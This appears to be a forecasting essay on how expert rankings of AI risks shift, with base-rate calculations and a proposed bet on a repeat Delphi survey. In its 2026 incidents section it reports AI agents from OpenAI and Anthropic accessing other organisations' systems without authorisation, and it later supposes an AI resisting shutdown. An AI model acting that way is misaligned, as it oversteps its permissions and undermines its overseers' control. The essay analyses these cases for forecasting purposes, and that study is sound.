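The panel's disputed 23% figure for rapid progress by 2030 was a prediction of what share of the panel would, in December 2030, choose the rapid scenario as closest to reality. A reader pointed out that this is not the probability of rapid progress, because someone certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid", and that those people will be wrong, would also answer 23%. The institute accepted the point and changed the wording of its summary.

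The correction matters for tracking opinion, because a rise in the figure to 35% in a later wave could mean that the panellists expect faster progress, or only that they expect their colleagues to be more easily impressed.

The panel's first three waves also provide a little evidence about how turnover affects its forecasts. In 408 comparisons between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists, researchers found 32 statistically significant differences, when chance alone would produce about 20. Replacing some economists with industry staff would hardly change the panel's forecasts of progress. It might still change a ranking of risks, since the interviews by Field and colleagues suggest that industry staff talk about automated AI research far more than academics do.

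### Funders and famous names

Social influence is easiest to trace through funding. Open Philanthropy, which helped fund the first AI safety grants in 2015, made AI safety a priority after what it called a "shallow investigation". According to *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value*, the investigation consisted of informal discussions with researchers and investors who had already publicly warned about AI. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, credited Bostrom's book and the 2015 open letter with changing his view. He had concluded that no academic field had the relevant expertise, and that nobody had clearly thought more about the problem than Bostrom and the staff of MIRI.

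So a few people's judgement persuaded a funder, whose money then let others work on the problem full time. In this way, social influence can lead to turnover, changing who is in the field. A student who takes a funded job in AI safety may never have changed their mind about AI risk, but the field gains another member who is worried about it. "Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety" (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, describes how web forums, career advice, forecasting and prize competitions help sustain the AI safety community, and how community-building and research reinforce each other.

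Karnofsky may have been right about who had thought hardest, so none of this shows that the worry is mistaken. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* charged that talk of extinction serves technology companies. Price replies that those raising the concern include some of the field's leading scientists, such as Stuart Russell, and that *Nature* had not assembled comparable expertise on the other side. Company researchers also insisted that their fears were sincere and not marketing, in video statements from September 2026 described in The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. They added that their companies celebrated people who build new models more than people who urge caution. If so, social pressure inside the companies at least partly discourages people from expressing worry.

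These replies answer the accusation of bad faith well, but they don't settle the milder claim that people's opinions depend on whom they trust. There is evidence for that claim in both camps. Rosenberg and colleagues found that for sceptics and worried participants alike, one of the most informative things to learn would be whether their own peers had changed their minds by 2030. The researchers think people would be more likely to take such a change as a sign of surprising new information than to follow their peers to fit in, but their study could not distinguish between the two explanations.

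### The incidents and warnings of 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic's Mythos became the first model to beat a small, weakly defended test network that the UK AI Security Institute uses to measure hacking ability. Within weeks, forecasters on the expert panel were citing the model to support different predictions of when a government would restrict an AI release. Those who predicted an early date took Anthropic's decision to hold Mythos back as proof that AI had become dangerous enough for governments to act, the Forecasting Research Institute reports. Those who predicted a later date argued that voluntary restraint by companies would take the place of government action.

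The incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face shows why a forecaster should date evidence from when people learn of it. An independent scientific panel set up by the UN General Assembly examined the case, and *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) summarises the panel's findings. The events ran from May to July. OpenAI's engineers saw some unauthorised traffic in May but understood its wider significance only after an audit in July. The evidence therefore existed for about two months before it could change anyone's mind about loss of control.

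After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own tests and eventually found four cases in which its models had accessed real organisations' systems without authorisation. These cases made the problem harder to dismiss as one company's carelessness. On 21 September the UN panel called the OpenAI case an early warning of one route to loss of control. It added that stopping this incident gave no assurance that people could keep control of more capable systems.

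These incidents are close to what the sceptics of 2023 said would persuade them, because they involved real behaviour and no human directed the individual steps. But they don't fully match the question about AI that copies itself and avoids shutdown. Asking the same 11 sceptics for new estimates would be an easy and unusually clear test of whether evidence changes experts' minds, but there seems to be no published follow-up.

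September's warnings look more like social influence. Early in the month Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years researching model training at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that two senior colleagues who were staying at Anthropic publicly backed parts of his account. One of them, Evan Hubinger, put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10%. Nolan compares this with the 10% median that machine-learning researchers gave when asked about loss of control in the Expert Survey. But that question had no time limit, so Hubinger's figure is much more pessimistic.

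Better-known people followed within days. Paul Christiano, a co-author of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", said he now saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). Dario Amodei called for the industry to slow down, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, quickly agreed.

It is much less clear that these people had changed their minds. Christiano's "now" suggests a recent change, at least about timing. But most of the September statements include no earlier estimate, and many of the speakers had worried about AI for years. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind, told Reuters that it was "on me and the rest of the field to be direct", which sounds more like a decision to speak up than a new belief. When one respected person says something risky in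 public, it becomes safer for others to say the same. The number of alarmed statements could then rise sharply even if private estimates had barely changed, which could mislead a forecaster who counts statements.

Turnover is too slow to explain a change within weeks, and a resignation like Coxon's slightly lowers the average worry among those who remain. Samuel Marks, the other colleague who backed him, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". If anxious newcomers were behind the change, one would expect junior employees to be more concerned. But some of Anthropic's most senior people are its founders, who left OpenAI to start a company focused on safety, so their concern may predate the company.

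New arguments don't explain much of the change either. The idea that machines could improve themselves beyond human control dates from 1959. The researchers who spoke out in September knew it well, though it may have been new to members of the public.

### What present data can't separate

The timing of the surveys is the biggest obstacle to learning what makes experts change their minds. Both of the panel's spring waves and the survey of security practitioners took place after Mythos appeared and before OpenAI disclosed the incident in July. The November survey on slowing or stopping frontier development has no earlier answers from the same people, so it can't show which event changed their views, or whether any did. Nobody has published rankings of AI risks by the same experts from before and after these events.

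Evidence and social influence also came close together. Even for the general public, accounts differ on when concern rose. The Reuters article in The Jerusalem Post dates the public's alarm from the July incident, while *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of attention after Coxon's post in September. Both may be right, because the resignation might have drawn far less attention if the incident hadn't come first.

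Company researchers present a further difficulty because they can see results that their employers haven't published. An outsider who becomes more worried because Hubinger is worried is following a prominent person, but may also be responding indirectly to evidence that only insiders have.

An experiment could separate some of these causes. A panel's organisers could give a random half of its members a technical account of the July incident and the other half the September statements, then ask everyone to rank the same list of risks as before. Reporting new members' answers separately would also show the effect of turnover. Most panellists have probably read about both the incident and the statements by now, which would make the results harder to interpret, so it would be best to prepare the experiment before the next incident.

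## Forecasting whether a new risk will take first place

Nobody has cleanly separated the causes of past changes in expert opinion, so forecasters have no tested theory of why experts change their views. They can still make a useful estimate on a narrow question, such as whether, if someone repeats the Delphi study by the end of 2029, the experts' top concern will be a risk that was outside their top five in 2025.

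Those five were weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%), power concentration (23.5%), disinformation and influence (22.1%), and loss of consensus reality and dangerous capabilities (21.6% each). Participants could choose up to three of the 24 risks, so the shares add up to at most 300%. The top five account for 115.6 percentage points of that, leaving at most 184.4 for the other 19, or an average of at most 9.7% each. A risk with that average share would have to gain about 17 percentage points to match the 2025 leader.

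### Terms for a bet

Two people could bet on the question if they agreed on these terms beforehand:

- The source is a new survey by Saeri and colleagues, or by another team using their questionnaire, with results out by 31 December 2029.
- Respondents meet the 2025 admission rule, and at least 100 of them answer. If there are several rounds, the last one counts.
- Each respondent chooses up to three of the 24 risks as the ones they are "most concerned about causing harm over the next 5 years".
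- The answer is yes if the risk with the largest share is not one of the five. If one of the five shares first place, the answer is no.
- If a new list splits one of the five, a win for any part of it counts as no. A risk with a new name belongs to the 2025 category that its definition fits best.

Under the last rule, the answer would be no if automated AI research got its own entry and came first, because the 2025 definition of dangerous capabilities already mentions AI development. Without such a rule, the organisers could produce a yes just by editing the list. But the rule also excludes what many people would call the biggest change of all, so anyone who mainly cares about automated AI research would need a separate question.

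If no comparable survey appears by the deadline, the bet should be void. Settling it with a survey of another group would be worse than leaving it unsettled, because different groups rank different risks first even in the same year. Saeri and colleagues give no date for a repeat, and they needed a sponsor (the Commonwealth Bank of Australia) and several hundred willing experts. A 40% chance of a comparable repeat by the deadline seems reasonable, but it is little more than a guess.

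The study's last round was in November 2025, and the results came out in June 2026. At the same pace, a repeat would have to finish by about May 2029 to be published in time. A repeat in autumn 2028 would leave three years between the two sets of answers, and the calculations below use that period.

Under these terms, a change in who answers the survey could still affect the result. Saeri and colleagues invited 826 people from their own database or on a colleague's recommendation, and 163 of them completed the survey. The other 109 participants, 40% of the panel, must have come through a public form or professional networks, which could easily attract a different mix of people next time. If the next group recruited that way were 30 percentage points more likely to choose misalignment than the last, its share of the whole panel would rise by 12 points without anyone changing their mind. A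 side bet on returning participants alone would avoid this problem.

### Four kinds of displacement

The top-ranked category could change in four ways. Power concentration is nearly tied with weapons and cyberattacks and could overtake them by a point or two. The organisers could rename or split a category. A known risk could rise from far down the list. Or a risk that nobody had described in 2025 could take first place. The first two changes would give a government little reason to change its plans.

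No published comparison shows the same group ranking the same list of AI risks at two dates, so the record contains no clear case of any kind. There are some arguable cases:

| Kind of displacement | Clear cases | Arguable cases |
|---|---|---|
| Swap among near-tied leaders | 0 | 1: superintelligent AI tied with nanotechnology weapons at Oxford in 2008, and later ranked alone at the top |
| Renamed or split category | 0 | 1: "false information" led among AI researchers in 2023, and "disinformation" in 2024 |
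| Known, low-ranked risk rising | 0 | 1: AI safety specialists gave misalignment the most weight in 2020, and wanted more effort on power concentration in 2026 |
| Risk nobody had described | 0 | 0 |

Each of these has a weakness. The Oxford poll compared technologies, and the later ranking was one philosopher's. The 2023 and 2024 surveys used different lists. The AI safety leaders in 2026 ranked effort rather than fear. Automated AI research is missing from the table because no group has yet ranked it even once.

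The empty last row raises the question of whether leading risks are always old ideas. So far they have been, at least in broad terms. Wiener described misalignment in 1960, about 60 years before safety researchers in a survey gave it half of the total probability. The outline of the 1972 Lake Como meeting mentions help for "political megalomaniacs" and better tools for persuading citizens, which roughly correspond to power concentration and disinformation. Michie had listed military dangers when planning that meeting. Good described automated AI research in 1959.

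These matches offer limited reassurance because they are loose, and nobody at Lake Como was thinking of deepfakes. The MIT repository lists 1,725 risks, so a future top-ranked risk will very likely have been described somewhere already. Discrimination by automated systems comes closest to an exception. The Lake Como outline doesn't clearly include it, and it had its own conference within two years of ProPublica's 2016 investigation, but no survey shows any group ranking it first.

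Power concentration fails a harder test, which is whether a risk had its own entry in an earlier survey. The 2020 survey of safety researchers had entries for war and misuse but none for a permanent takeover by people using AI. So a forecaster should worry more about known risks that surveys leave out than about risks nobody has thought of.

### From counts to a base rate

A base rate is how often an event of some kind has happened in comparable past periods. With little data, the usual formula is Laplace's rule of succession. If there were k displacements in n intervals, the chance of one in the next interval is:

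(k + 1) / (n + 2)

The rule adds two imaginary intervals to the real ones, one with a change and one without, so that a short record never produces a probability of 0% or 100%. Suppose there had been two changes in five intervals of four years. The chance per interval would be:

(2 + 1) / (5 + 2) ≈ 43%

To convert this to three years, assume that the rate is constant. The chance of no change in four years is 57%, so the chance of at least one change in three years is:

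1 − 0.57^(3/4) ≈ 34%

The real counts are much thinner. On a strict reading there are no changes in no intervals, and the rule gives 1/2, which comes entirely from the imaginary intervals. On a looser reading there are two intervals, from AI researchers between October 2023 and mid-2024 and from AI safety specialists between August 2020 and February 2026. Whether anything changed in them depends on how finely the risks are divided:

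| Division of the risks | Changes | Intervals | Chance per interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All misalignment together, and all false information together | 1 | 2 | 50% |
| Misalignment in three parts, as in the 2020 survey, so that no risk led and that interval drops out | 0 | 1 | 33% |
| "False information" and "disinformation" as separate risks | 2 | 2 | 75% |

The conversion to three years makes matters worse. The 33% comes from a single interval of about nine months, and three years contain four of those:

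1 − (1 − 1/3)⁴ ≈ 80%

So the one interval in which nothing changed implies an 80% chance of a change. The AI safety specialists' interval, in which something arguably did change, implies a 67% chance over five and a half years and therefore only about 45% over three. This result is absurd. With so little data, it mostly reflects the rule's assumptions, because the imaginary intervals outweigh the real one and the conversion then multiplies their effect.

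These figures cover any displacement, but the bet is about displacement by an outsider, for which the sizes of past shifts are a better guide than the counts. In the Expert Survey, the share giving at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome fell by 10 points between 2022 and 2023, and the share wanting more priority for safety research rose by 19 points between 2016 and 2022. The top of the list was so close in 2025 that the next leader might not need more than about 25%. A risk that starts at 10% would need a shift about as large as the larger of these, in half the time, while one that starts at 18% would need a much smaller shift.

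### Why a forecaster's own number shouldn't be expected to rise

Many people became more worried about AI each time a better model came out, even if they had expected it. In *Predictable updating about AI risk*, Carlsmith (2023) argues that this is a mistake. A rational person's current probability must equal the average of the probabilities they might hold later, weighted by how likely each is, as in the earlier example of the sceptic.

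So nobody should think there is more than a 1/x chance that their probability will grow x-fold. Someone who gives the bet a 25% chance should see at most a one-in-two chance of ever reaching 50%, and at most a one-in-three chance of ever reaching 75%. If they think they'll very likely be at 50% in a year, their real estimate is already above 25%.

Carlsmith had made this mistake. In a 2021 report he put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that sufficiently advanced systems would exist by then at 65%. Together these imply a risk of only about 8% if such systems did exist. When he imagined actually facing machines that outdo people at science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be far more frightened than an 8% risk would warrant. He soon more than doubled his estimate. He advises admitting the error in such cases rather than staying near the old number for the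 sake of consistency.

The direction of a change can still be predictable. In an example that Carlsmith takes from Katja Grace, a boat is heading down a river. There is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead, and if there is no waterfall, a sign one mile ahead will say so. One waterfall in ten is big enough to kill the passengers, so their risk of death is 8%. Most likely they will pass the first mile without seeing a sign, and the risk will rise to 10%. But there is also a 20% chance that they see the sign and the risk drops to zero:

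0.80 × 10% + 0.20 × 0% = 8%

A change in experts' ranking of risks can be predictable even if every expert is perfectly rational. Suppose 100 experts agree about two risks. Risk A has a 9% chance of causing a catastrophe however fast AI develops. Risk B has a 10% chance if rapid progress continues, which they consider 80% likely, and no chance otherwise. They therefore put B at 8% today, and all of them rank A first. If rapid progress does continue, B rises to 10% and they all rank B first. The ranking therefore has an 80% chance of reversing, even though the experts don't expect their probability for B to rise on average.

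Changes in a real group's ranking can also be predictable for more ordinary reasons. Some members read about an incident months after others do. New people join, and a question about the next five years covers later years each time it is asked. Experts may also believe something in the abstract but not feel it until they see it, as Carlsmith reports of himself. A forecaster who spots one of these patterns can predict a change in the group's ranking without expecting their own view of the danger to change.

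### Checking for overreaction

A forecaster who follows the news for three years may change the estimate dozens of times. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, offer a way to check whether such changes are excessive without knowing what the right answers were. They define two quantities for a series of probabilities p:

movement = the sum of the squared changes in p

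uncertainty = p × (1 − p)

For a rational person, expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty. People who keep changing their minds should, on average, be learning something.

Two coin tosses show how this works. Before the first toss, the chance of two heads is 25%, so the uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75 = 3/16. If the first coin lands heads, the probability rises to 50% and then goes to either 100% or 0%, and the movement is 5/16 either way. If it lands tails, the probability falls straight to 0%, a movement of 1/16. The average movement is 3/16, which equals the uncertainty that the tosses remove.

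Now suppose a forecaster goes from 5% to 25% after an alarming week, and back to 5% a month later:

movement = 0.20² + 0.20² = 0.08

reduction in uncertainty = 0.05 × 0.95 − 0.05 × 0.95 = 0

The forecaster's estimate ended where it started, which suggests overreaction. But one swing doesn't prove it, because a rational person sometimes gets a false alarm. By the 1/x rule, the chance that a rational person's estimate will rise from 5% to 25% is at most one in five. On the way back, the probability that the event *won't* happen rises from 75% to 95%, and the chance of that is at most 75/95, or 79%. A rational person could therefore make the round trip with a probability of up to 16%. For two round trips in a row, the limit is about 2.5%, which would be hard to attribute to bad luck.

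The main test in the paper pools many forecasts. Augenblick and Rabin advise using it only when total movement is at least 3, which would take 38 swings of this size. They applied it to forecasts that more than 3,000 people made about nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, these forecasts moved 20% more than the reduction in uncertainty justified. Prices on a large sports betting market, by contrast, showed almost no excess movement after the researchers removed very short-term fluctuations.

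The test works for one person's probability of a definite event, but not for the share of experts who choose a risk, which can rise from 5% to 25% and fall back because fashions or panels change. A forecaster could use it to check whether their own record on this bet looks jumpy, but not whether a field has overreacted.

Forecasters may also underreact to evidence. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found, in an experiment and in data from betting and financial markets, that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence. If AI forecasters are similar, they will revise their forecasts too much after each new open letter and too little after a serious incident.

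### A 2020 forecast of expert opinion

Forecasts of what experts think have often been poor. Rob Bensinger overestimated agreement among safety researchers by more than 20 points, and language researchers misjudged their own colleagues' view of scaling by 30 points. Those were guesses about opinions at or near the time. In 2020 Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher then at Berkeley, attempted the harder task of forecasting when opinion would change. The research organisation Ought turned his forecast into a contest, described in *Competition amplify Rohin's prediction on AGI researchers*.

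Shah imagined talking every year to the 1,000 best-paid AI researchers in industry and the 1,000 most-cited in academia. Shah asked when at least half of those whose work relates to artificial general intelligence would understand the main safety concerns and agree that people must solve at least one of them before building superintelligent AI.

His median estimate was that roughly human-level AI was about 20 years away. He thought a "warning shot", an event that made the danger vivid, would probably come a few years before that, and agreement would then spread through the field in one to ten years. His median for that agreement was therefore also about 20 years away, around 2040. He allowed 10% for there being no clear warning before superintelligence, 15% for researchers not reacting enough, and another 10% for everything happening after 2100, which gave a 35% chance of "after 2100 or never".

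Other people then had a few weeks to change his mind or to predict how it would change. Some thought that a majority of the relevant researchers might already agree. Shah replied that his threshold required researchers to understand three specific problems, not just to think that safety was important. His final forecast gave a 3% chance that the threshold had already been met, up from 0.1%, and a 40% chance that it would be met after 2100 or never. By the 1/x rule, someone who believed 0.1% should have given at most a one in 30 chance of ever raising that estimate to 3%. Shah said afterwards that 0.1% had been far too confident.

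Ethan Perez won the prize for predicting Shah's final answer. Perez assumed that Shah wouldn't change his mind much, and adjusted each part of the original forecast according to the number and popularity of the comments. Details such as which researchers are counted can affect a forecast more than any argument about AI. Another participant, Jacob Pfau, looked through the 20 most-cited researchers and at first gave a 65% chance that the threshold would be reached within a couple of years. Pfau had misread which researchers belonged in the denominator, and after noticing this revised the estimate of current agreement to about a third.

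The contest also showed how much Laplace's rule depends on when the counting begins, as Shah pointed out. If it begins with the Dartmouth conference of 1956, where AI research got its name, there had been 64 years without a majority, and the chance of one in the next year is 1/66, or 1.5%. If it begins with Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in 2014, there had been six such years, and the chance is 1/8, or 12.5%.

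Nobody can score Shah's forecast properly, because the interviews were imaginary. The closest recent evidence is the November 2026 survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. It suggests that 2040 may be too late a date, although favouring a slowdown or stop isn't the same as understanding three technical problems. The sequence Shah forecast, an alarming event followed by spreading agreement, still looks broadly plausible after 2026.

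### The recent record on AI progress

A forecast about opinion in 2028 also depends on what AI will be able to do by then, and recent forecasts of AI capabilities have mostly been too cautious. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions, including his own. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they said would happen in six months took six to 18 months.

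| Subject | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% solved by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| AI solves a famous open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | AI researchers surveyed in December 2024: about 2054, as a median | September 2026 |
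| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Large effects on employment and GDP | Most forecasters: not yet | None by October 2026 |

The misses in the table aren't independent, so they aren't five separate proofs that forecasters are always too slow. Todd explains that progress sped up in 2024, and that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend would last, so he often forecast a rate between the old trend and the new one. That one mistake would make a forecaster miss on mathematics, programming and revenue at once. Todd's own predictions improved once he corrected for it.

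The last row matters most for ranking risks. People underestimated what AI could do but were right that the economy would mostly stay the same. So a forecaster should expect striking demonstrations earlier than experts predict, without assuming that social harms such as mass unemployment will also come that early.

### The candidates

A good early sign should be something that people don't already expect and that would change their minds. In 2025, the evaluator METR and the Forecasting Research Institute tested a way to find such signs with eight experts and ten superforecasters. Asked how likely AI progress was to triple in speed before 2029, the experts gave a median of 20% and the superforecasters 8%. When they were asked to suppose that AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the medians became 20.5% and 18%, so this sign would bring the two groups close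 together. They would learn little from AI beating people at research tasks that take a day, because many participants already expected that by 2027. The pilot was tiny, but its method is a sensible way to choose which signs to watch.

AI misalignment is the strongest candidate for first place outside the 2025 top five. Participants in the Delphi study gave it about a 17% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, close to the figure for power concentration. Since then, OpenAI's agents have broken into another company's systems without anyone telling them to. But respondents worried by that incident could equally choose "dangerous capabilities" or "weapons and cyberattacks", both already in the top five. Misalignment would be more likely to take first place if, outside a test, an AI system resisted people's attempts to stop it and nobody could easily blame hackers or careless engineers.

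Mass unemployment would fall under "inequality and unemployment" on the list. This was one of the five risks whose chance of catastrophe stayed above 10% even with sensible precautions. It also affects people the experts know personally, which could strongly influence their answers to a question about concern. Large job losses haven't happened so far. The early sign would be a sustained rise in unemployment in occupations that use AI heavily while the rest of the economy grows.

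Competitive dynamics tied for first place by severity but were not among the top five concerns. Fear of automated AI research could raise their ranking, because companies that hand over their research to AI may feel unable to stop while rivals continue. METR's month-long research projects would be a good indicator of this shift. But most people who fear automated research would probably name its consequences as their top concern rather than the race between companies.

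Power concentration may well be the next risk to rank first. It was only 3.3 points behind first place in 2025, and AI safety leaders have since ranked it first for extra effort. But it is already in the top five, so its moving into first place would be a swap, and the answer to the bet would be no. An early sign would be security practitioners or machine-learning researchers starting to name it as often as AI safety leaders do. They would probably start doing so if a political leader used AI to do without reluctant officials or soldiers.

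A biological attack carried out with AI's help would hardly affect the bet, because it belongs to weapons and cyberattacks, which already ranked first in 2025. If anything, it would make a newcomer less likely to take first place. An early sign of such an attack would be a failed attempt in which investigators could show that an AI system supplied something the attackers couldn't have found elsewhere. If the organisers of a repeat then gave biological weapons a separate entry, that entry might come first, but the result would still count as a no under the terms above.

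The welfare of AI systems is the risk least likely to take first place by 2029, though its low rating in 2025 is poor evidence of what experts think. Saeri and colleagues left it out of their charts because their scale of harm covered people and institutions but not AI systems. When asked who was responsible for the risk, participants disagreed about whether it harmed AI systems or humans. An early sign of change would be a survey whose scale counts AI systems as possible victims. AI systems using charming human avatars or arguing well for their own sentience would be more visible signs, but might be less reliable. Carlsmith warns against becoming much more convinced that AI systems are sentient just because they start doing these things, since anyone can predict both now.

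The bet could also come out as yes even if experts' concerns had changed little. Deliberate disinformation was in the top five, but accidental false information was not. If respondents switched from the first to the second, a "new" risk would have taken first place.

### A 25% chance

If a comparable repeat takes place, the chance that a risk from outside the 2025 top five leads it is around 25%, with a reasonable range of 15% to 35%. The figures in this table are judgements and not the output of a formula:

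| Leader of the repeat | Answer to the bet | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks, including biological attack | No | 35% |
| Power concentration | No | 20% |
| Disinformation, loss of consensus reality or dangerous capabilities | No | 20% |
| AI misalignment | Yes | 10% |
| Inequality and unemployment | Yes | 7% |
| Competitive dynamics | Yes | 4% |
| Any other risk, including false information and AI welfare | Yes | 4% |

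Some change at the top is more likely than not, because the leaders were so close in 2025. The estimate for a newcomer is much lower because most of the alarming news of 2026 fits the existing top five at least as well as it fits anything else. It isn't lower still because recent AI progress has outrun most forecasts, and because the question about top concerns lets experts react to news outside their own speciality. Since there may be no repeat at all, the chance that anyone will read such a result by the end of 2029 is only about 10%:

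0.40 × 25% = 10%

Some news should change the estimate substantially. If misalignment exceeded 20% in a similar interim survey, the chance of a new risk taking first place might rise to 40%. After an AI-assisted biological attack, 10% would be more reasonable. A published plan for the repeat survey would also matter, because it would show whether the organisers had changed the list of risks or how they recruited experts.

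The largest increase would follow a disaster that plainly belonged to a risk outside the five, such as deaths caused by an AI system that people tried and failed to shut down, or sudden mass layoffs. Suppose there is a 20% chance of one before the repeat, and that it would raise the estimate to 60%. For the total to remain 25%, the estimate without such a disaster has to be about 16%:

0.20 × 60% + 0.80 × 16% ≈ 25%

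A forecaster who starts at 25% should therefore lower that estimate gradually as months pass without a disaster of this kind.
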